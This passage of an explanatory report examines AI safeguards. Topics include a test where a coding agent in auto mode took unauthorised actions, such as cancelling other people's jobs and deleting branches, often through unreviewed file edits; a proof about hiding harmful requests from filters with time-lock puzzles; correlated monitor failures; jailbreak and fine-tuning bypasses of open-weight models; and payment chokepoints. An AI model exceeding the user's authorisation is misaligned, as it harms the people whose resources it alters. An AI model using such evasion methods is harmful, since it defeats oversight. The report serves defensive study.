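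A fixed rule used the ticket number, the owner and the system to determine what the user had authorised for each request. The test environment also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another person's job with nearly the same name.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81% (uncertainty range about 74% to 87%).

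| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it didn't review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits mattered because the simulated systems kept their records in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the record directly. The classifier would have checked a command to cancel someone else's job, but it didn't check an edit that removed the same job from the list. In the stored-file tasks, 49 of the 78 misses were edits like this. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier.

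This is less of a problem in many workplaces, because a real cluster is unlikely to keep its job list in an engineer's project folder. The gap matters more where project files control live systems, as at companies that manage their servers through configuration files. Anthropic's other reason for the exemption is that users can review edits afterwards. That is a good safeguard if someone looks before the edit takes effect, which is less likely when an agent works unattended.

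The edits account for less than half of the 115 misses. The classifier reviewed and allowed the other 64 actions. Among the actions it reviewed, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block did not indicate that an action was unauthorised. Auto mode did better on cancelling jobs than it did overall, blocking 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones. On restarting services, it blocked 13 of 40 authorised actions, but retries inflated that count because the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time.

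Anthropic uses branch deletion, in its "clean up old branches" example, to illustrate what auto mode would block. In the test, however, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches, probably because its classifier doesn't receive the list of branches. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on how sweeping an action looks. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 78% when the request was broadest, although differences between the tasks explain some of that gap.

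Auto mode's overall benefit on these tasks was small. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely with all permission checks off and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Each task ran only once in each mode, so the difference could be due to chance.

The 81% isn't comparable with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March. In all of Anthropic's 52 cases, a person had noticed that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues built cases in which the right and wrong targets look almost alike. A classifier may recognise an attempt to wipe a database and still be unable to choose between two similar job numbers. Their 81% also counts edits that never reached the classifier. Even the 70.3% for reviewed actions comes from tasks designed to be hard. Ji and colleagues say the contrast reflects the different workloads, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

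The results cover one agent model in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public, but the changes it describes wouldn't reveal who owns a job on a cluster. The results also depend on labels from an AI model, Claude Opus, which judged whether each action was authorised. A person who relabelled 50 of the actions agreed with Claude on 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

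### What a cheap filter can't guarantee

Better information might fix many of those mistakes, but it may not be enough when harmful requests are disguised. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model itself can recognise every harmful request.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. A small example starts with the number 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results run 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut:

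- With 77, powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps.
- Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60.
- The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16.

If the number is too large for others to factor, only the person who chose it can use the shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The person who chose the number can make this take as long as they like by setting how many squarings are required.

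In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hides the result in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a filter that has to finish much sooner can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter can send test prompts to the model during its training but can't inspect the model's internal workings. Finally, it requires a wide variety of innocent prompts, because otherwise there would be too little randomness to hide anything in.

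The theorem's biggest limitation is the model it relies on, which searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. Because low-compute filtering fails for this model, the theorem rules out a guarantee that such filtering works for every model, but it doesn't predict how often a real filter misses harmful requests to a real chatbot. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in software on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a reason to take the result seriously, though it doesn't show that this weakness will appear in practice.

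The main theorem also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model. They also prove that more powerful filters can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key. The theorem also doesn't cover checks that read a model's internal numbers, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers, though such a probe could still miss a hidden request.

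For checks on a model's output, Ball and colleagues prove a related result that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the proof concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognise, because it shows only in the output's effect on the world. Their example is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. An agent's instruction to delete a database has to reach the database as a deletion, however well an attacker hid the original request.

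The main theorem is most relevant to systems that first run a filter that uses little compute and send only what it flags to a stronger one. Anthropic uses this design for weapons requests and in auto mode. If an attack gets past the first filter, the stronger one never checks it.

### What a second check adds

When a check misses harmful items, the usual remedy is to add another check. How much that helps depends on what the system does when one check blocks an item and the other allows it. Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

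If two checks each miss 10% of harmful items independently, and either one can block an item, only 1% of harmful items (10% × 10%) get through. But a harmless item must also pass both checks, so the false positive rate nearly doubles. If the system blocks an item only when both checks flag it, it blocks fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones through.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False positive rate |
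|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 1% |
| Two checks, either can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Two checks, both must agree to block | 19% | 0.01% |

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege belongs in the second row. The slides illustrate it with a missile that launches only if two people agree. Either person can stop the launch, so a wrongful launch happens only if both fail.

Auto mode belongs in the last row because it blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it. Adding a more careful stage therefore raised its miss rate from 6.6% to 17% in Anthropic's March tests.

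As with a single check's threshold, the better arrangement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A provider can also mix the two, for example by letting any check hold a message but requiring a second opinion before deleting it.

False alarms limit the first approach. If any of five independent checks can block an item, each with a 1% false positive rate, together they would block almost 5% of harmless items.

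### Shared blind spots

The drop from 10% to 1% depends on the checks making different mistakes. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for two checks that can each block. If their miss rates are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of harmful items that both miss is:

a × b + ρ × √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

When both miss rates are 10%, this simplifies to 1% + ρ × 9%.

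| Correlation between misses | Harmful items that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (the same misses) | 10% |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing except its false alarms.

Adding more layers doesn't fix a weakness that they all share. Suppose a new kind of disguise gets 2% of harmful items past every check, and each check independently misses 10% of the rest. Two checks would miss 2% + 98% × 1%, or about 3%. A third would reduce that to 2.1%, but no number of further checks could bring it below 2%. Eslamimehr warns that layers tend to fail together when they share training data, an underlying model, definitions of what is harmful, or infrastructure.

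Auto mode's classifier can share weaknesses with the agent it guards. Anthropic wrote in March that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Ji and colleagues used as the agent in their test. If both misread a vague request the same way, the classifier's check is of little use. Nobody has reported how many of the misses in that test had this cause. Repeating the test with a classifier from another developer would help to find out.

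In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the auto mode classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed. 110 commands got past both checks, compared with about 100 expected if the two had failed independently. Because this correlation was low, at about 0.09, the testers added little mainly because they missed so much overall.

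The monitor that reviewed the break-ins during Anthropic's tests is a clearer example of a shared blind spot. It did far better on Mythos 5 once Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the monitor's input. The monitor had adopted the agent's mistake from that reasoning, and was more independent without it.

In the NCSC's invoice case, the layers relied on different things. The mail filter let through 2.8% of the emails, staff clicked on 28% of those, and the malware installed itself after 7% of the clicks. Multiplying these rates gives one infection per 1,800 emails. The calculation holds even if the layers aren't independent, because each rate covers only what the previous layer let through. A company can measure a new layer's value in the same way, by testing it on items its existing checks have missed.

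Tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggest that a second layer can stop many of the attacks that get past the first. The tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Prompt injections succeeded in 19% of attempts when Codex ran with full access and in 5.8% when its automatic reviewer was on, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published the results, so the current figure may differ.

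Checks are more likely to fail independently when they use different evidence than when they judge the same text. For example, a mail server's record of the sender, an accountant's knowledge of what the company ordered and a bank's payment limit are unlikely to fail for the same reason. That is an argument for spreading checks across stages, although an attacker with a stolen email account can get past both the mail server's check and the accountant's.

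### Provenance marks

Extra stages don't always provide extra protection. A provenance mark, a machine-readable sign that content came from an AI tool, works only if the tool attaches it, platforms keep it and check for it, and an app shows viewers a label they understand.

The two main ways to mark generated content are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. It can include a digital signature and details of the tool used, but it can be lost when a platform converts the file to another format or a user takes a screenshot. A watermark is a faint pattern in the content, such as small changes to pixels or to a model's choice of words. It is more likely to survive copying, but a platform needs the right detector to find it, and heavy editing can still destroy it. Ball and colleagues note that no text watermark can withstand every change,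 since someone can always delete the text, so any proof that a watermark survives must cover only a limited set of edits.

A provenance mark reaches viewers only if every step succeeds, so the success rates multiply, whereas with checks that can each block content, the miss rates multiply. Suppose tools attach marks to 90% of AI-made images, platforms keep half of those marks, and apps display 60% of the ones that remain. Viewers would see a label on 90% × 50% × 60% = 27% of the images. Marking every image would raise that only to 30%, while getting platforms to keep 90% of the marks would raise it to almost 49%. These figures are invented, but they show why effort spent marking images at generation can be wasted if platforms discard the marks.

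All four kinds of bypass apply to marks. Someone can choose a tool that doesn't add them, and a person running an open-weight model may be able to leave them out. Marks are therefore more useful for identifying content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, and such content may be a large share of what platforms carry. A missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is a real photograph, because the image may be a fake that lost its mark. If labels become common, some viewers may trust unlabelled fakes more.

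A mark also doesn't show whether content is harmful. A fake intimate image violates the person it shows even if it is correctly labeled, and an AI-written invoice may be honest.

### The EU marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio at generation, in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

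The extra four months came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duty began. The law firm Ropes & Gray says this is the only extension the amendment made to Article 50. Providers could also follow a voluntary code, which the European Commission announced on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

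Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems to produce content, have a separate duty to tell people when they publish a deepfake or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. This duty has applied since 2 August, with no extra time for older systems. ComplianceHub.Wiki points out that deployers therefore had to label their deepfakes during those four months even if the tool that made them didn't yet add a mark. They could comply because a visible label doesn't depend on a hidden mark, but a platform that received an unmarked file had nothing machine-readable to check.

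FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, describes Article 50's requirements as split between providers and deployers. A social network that only carries other people's uploads is neither, so the article doesn't require it to preserve a provider's mark or show it to viewers. A provider could comply fully and still have its marks lost when users post their images.

Older systems may be the hardest to bring into compliance. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a developer can design marking into a new system, but has to distribute the change to a system already in use. For a hosted image tool, that can mean one update on the provider's computers. If customers run their own copies, each has to install the update, and some may never do so. The duty for older systems took effect only days ago, so it is too early to judge how many providers have complied.

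## What survives inside a model once its weights are public

Customers who run their own copy of an image tool can ignore an update that adds provenance marks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can also leave out or undo most of a hosted model's other safeguards. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, so some developers now try to make open-weight models safer by controlling what the models learn.

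### What publication does to each safeguard

The published weights contain only the model, so someone who downloads them can run it without the developer's classifiers. Account bans stop working too, because the user doesn't need an account. The developer can't see what people do with their copies. If it discovers a weakness later, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

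Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects come with the download. But it mostly changes when the model answers and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A user can reverse it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid earlier attempts. Each step adjusts the weights once, after processing one batch of examples.

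Many users won't have to retrain a model to misuse it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its testers met few refusals and easily got past them. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped develop attacks on software without objecting.

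In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI's experience with other open models has been similar.

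| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a copy that someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Can check every request and answer | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Let the provider find and stop a persistent offender | Have no effect |
| Refusal training | Blocks some harmful requests | Works until someone trains it away |
| Filtered training data | Leaves the model ignorant of a subject | Still leaves it ignorant, until someone supplies the missing knowledge |

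### A model that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the ignorance in the last row would persist, using biology related to biological weapons. They measured knowledge of this subject with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover related topics, such as the genetics of viruses.

To build the filter, a language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, read the rest and decided which to remove. The classifier's work took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the final model. Anthropic's newer classifiers use the same two-stage design.

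The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong one skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The weak one did the same in the main training phase and used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, where it removed about 5% of the documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong one. The results are therefore better evidence about blunt keyword removal than about the two-stage design.

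Such a crude rule would block far too many harmless requests if a chatbot applied it to its users. When the rule filters training data, a false alarm removes only one document, and the model can often learn the same harmless facts from another.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they prepared two harder versions of the test. The first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The second scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

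Before any tampering, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the biology that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the other safeguards.

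Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the sensitive biology. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore disable some safeguards by accident, but it probably wouldn't undo the filtering.

The team tried at most 10,000 steps, so that number isn't a breaking point. Those steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a determined group could run many times more.

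Filtering caused no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The team tested school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of these checks because those subjects overlap with the removed material. A virologist might notice a larger loss than the published averages suggest.

The clearest weakness appeared when the team supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came before each question. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

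O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find such a document can also read it without the model's help. That is a fair answer when one page contains everything the person needs, but it is less reassuring when the person has fifty technical papers and needs help to understand and combine them.

The same property could be useful on a hosted model. A provider could train the model without the sensitive material, then connect it to a library of that material only for vetted researchers.

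The team also trained the models on false biology texts in place of the missing facts. This didn't suppress the knowledge any better than filtering did, and it often raised the models' scores. The team suspects the texts still made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

These results all come from small models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many, and may be able to infer some missing facts from related ones. Researchers are also looking for other ways to keep a model from gaining the knowledge it lacks. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called recent work by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" potentially promising, but he gave no results.

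### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a model of that size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and in some of the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

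Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
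| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points when it included the security material. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

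One likely reason is that hacking is largely a skill. A model can't state which mutations a virus acquired in an experiment unless it has read about them or can infer them. But to exploit a software flaw, it mainly has to read code closely, test ideas and keep going after failures, all of which it learns from ordinary programming. A developer can't filter out those abilities without making the model a worse programmer.

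Moonshot's test also resembles an open-book exam, because the model receives the program's source code and a short hint. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well in open-book conditions too.

The comparison doesn't prove that filtering works for facts and fails for skills. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. The 81% applies only to the model as released, so it doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

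*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, a narrower goal than making the model harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker at cyberattacks than closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's open model before the removal and below it afterward.

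However, if every developer promises only to stay behind the leader, each advance by the leader permits a more dangerous open release.

### Publication as the last check

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October 2026. By 5 November, the weights were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Before publishing the weights, Moonshot could still have changed the model, added a classifier or withdrawn it, so the decision to publish was its last check that applied to every user.

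A developer can't undo publication but can always publish later, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety for an open release than for a hosted one. Waiting also delays the benefits of an open release. AISI points out that open models let people keep their data on their own computers and rely on a model that nobody else can change or retire.

A test before publication also has to cover what users could turn the model into. A model that refuses a request as released may comply once someone has removed its refusals, trained it on new material or connected it to a search engine. Similarly, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared Kimi K3 with American models, it turned off the safeguards around the American models to measure their capabilities.

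### What a few months' delay buys

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability before open ones do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models performed about as well on cyberattacks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack alone. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

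AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Fasano and colleagues partly answered that question in September, when they found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

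Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Defenders need time to fix a flaw and distribute the fix, as well as to find the flaw. Suppose finding it takes two months, writing the fix takes one, and getting the fix onto most computers takes three. That adds up to six months, so a seven-month lead is long enough but a four-month lead isn't.

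A fix can help attackers before users receive it, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This worked for six releases of the browser and cost roughly $1,000 each time. A few months' delay in open models helps much less when a company installs updates late or a browser maker ships them late.

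Delay also helps only when defenders can use the time to prepare. A software company can repair its code, but a woman whose photograph is online can do very little before an open image model can make a convincing fake of her.

### The dispute over open weights in summer 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that on 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other organisations published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. PPC Land initially counted 77 signatories, while Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250.

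Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI, push prices down and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need equally capable models.

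The signatories also dispute that closed models are safe by default. Someone can break into a closed system or misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the provider's classifiers and account bans can't protect people from that copy either. Relying on a few closed models would also create single points of failure. With open models, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards.

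O'Brien and colleagues' experiment supports that last argument. They published their models so others could study them, and their lead institution, EleutherAI, signed the letter. But a better safeguard protects only models that developers release after it is developed.

Anthropic didn't sign. The Next Web quotes a critic who thought this was because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the missing names were more interesting than the ones on the list. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in closed models. Many signatories have one in open models, since they sell the chips and computing services used to run them, but neither interest determines whose argument is right.

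Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. In his view, forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, because law-abiding American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He would rather limit China's access to advanced chips and stop companies from training models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

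He disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the reverse is at least as likely, and gives biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

The answer probably differs between subjects. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect older software that rarely gets a security review, and a hospital that can't send its code to an outside provider may have no other way to do this. The Firefox result shows that attackers can use the same ability. Vaccines take far longer to produce than software updates, so Amodei's case is stronger for biology than for hacking.

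Amodei proposes compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Developers would then no longer decide alone whether to publish. An open model that passed could still be released, so the proposal doesn't assume that open weights are too risky.

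It would work only if nearly every country with capable developers took part, because once one developer publishes an untested model, people everywhere can download it. Amodei accepts that this includes China, and he thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

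## Chokepoints outside the model, from payment to app stores

Anyone can download a published image model for free, but the operator of a nudifier, a service that sells fake nudes, also needs computers to run the model, a web address, a way for customers to find the site and a way to take their money. Other companies supply most of this, and each of them could refuse. How much a refusal hurts the operator depends on how quickly they can find another supplier.

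Spam sellers depended on outside suppliers in the same way, and two studies from 2011 and 2012 measured which supplier's loss would hurt them most.

### Following spam to the bank

In 2010, spammers were sending tens of billions of messages a day, and most anti-spam companies worked on blocking them. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) studied what happened after someone clicked a link. The team collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and picked out shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. The shops used 69,002 web domains, but the team traced them to 45 sales organisations, which ran the shops and handled payment. Independent spammers brought in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

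One purchase could involve companies in half a dozen countries. On 27 October 2010, a network of infected computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a domain name sold by a Russian registrar. A machine in China directed the buyer's browser to a shop hosted in Brazil, and the payment page ran in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and ten days later a package arrived from India.

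Anyone can look up a site's registrar and host, but the seller's bank shows up only when someone pays. The team therefore ordered goods from the major organisations, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 got far enough for the card issuer's records to reveal the seller's bank. To limit any harm, the team bought only things like herbal pills and software they already had a licence for, and paid no organisation more than $277.

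| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk, from any of about 900 registrars |
| Web hosting | The largest host carried just over 10% of the web servers | A new host on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks served more than 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, with setup fees and money the provider could hold back |

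The 95% figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each organisation, so it isn't a share of sales. The team also assumed that all of an organisation's shops used the same bank, though it found only two exceptions. The figure excludes phishing, where the criminal steals money or passwords without running a shop.

The follow-up purchases are good evidence that banks were hard to replace. Many of the organisations changed banks over the next four months, but the team found only one bank it hadn't already seen.

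Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the sellers' banks would work fast enough, partly because the sales might be legal in those banks' countries. They suggested that American banks keep a list of the sellers' banks and refuse to pay them for certain kinds of goods. With a few test purchases, the list could be updated faster than a seller could open a new account. US card issuers had already restricted some online gambling payments in a similar way.

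### What happened when accounts closed

From late 2011, trademark owners tried a version of this. They bought goods from the shops and reported them to the card networks, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) obtained data on about 170 of these complaints and placed 429 successful orders with 40 organisations over two years to see where the money went next.

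After a complaint, the account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. Accounts also close for other reasons, so the team compared the two groups. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the result of the next purchases after an account went out of use.

| Next purchases | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
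| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| Never succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to leave their banks, but it is less clear whether they stopped sales. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but that figure is based on 16 accounts.

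The software traders' messages to each other are more convincing. Repeated payment failures led a participant in a Russian-language forum to announce, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's name for its counterfeit software). McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because one software company went after every seller and then every new account, so no bank had a reason to take them on. The complaints against drug sellers were patchier, and the drug trade was bigger and richer.

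Providers that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. Even if it found another bank, a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million, while the test purchase that led to the complaint cost a few tens of dollars.

Some sellers adapted by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents to weed out test buyers. This hurt the sellers too, since real customers disliked it. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Two software sellers dropped the products of the company that was complaining. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so they kept their banks and went on selling other companies' software.

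Others hid what they were selling. The share of drug payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10% when the research began to close to 70% by the end. One software seller ran payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements were fragile, because a bank that noticed could close the account without waiting for a trademark owner to act. Some sellers turned to bank transfers, cash on delivery or bitcoin, but the software sellers who tried to do without cards had little success.

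### What a nudifier needs

The nudifier trade looks a lot like the spam trade. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes services that sell credits with names like "gems" and pay commission for customer referrals. One service says its partners have earned $2.6 million this way, a claim Graphika couldn't verify.

Nudify sites also rely on large web companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 of the sites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages, appeared to serve 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a fairly small number of connected operators run many of the sites.

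If Amazon and Cloudflare dropped these customers, many of the sites would go offline. Judging by the spam figures, the sites could soon find another host, and they could replace Google's sign-in with a form that asks for an email address. Supplier concentration alone is therefore weak evidence of how long a refusal would keep a site down.

App makers can't easily replace the customers they reach through app stores. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Both stores already banned such apps. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* gives the apps' combined downloads as more than 700 million and their revenue as more than $117 million, of which the stores took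 a share. The download figure includes people who downloaded the apps for other purposes, so it doesn't measure how many people made fake nudes.

Apple removed 28 of the nudify apps after the investigators and CNBC contacted it (People of Color in Tech, 2026). In April, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that the stores' own search and advertising were leading people to more of them, including 31 rated as suitable for minors. The investigators found apps by typing words such as "nudify" and "undress" into the search box (Bloomberg, *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them*, 2026), and Apple and Google could have run the same searches with almost no effort.

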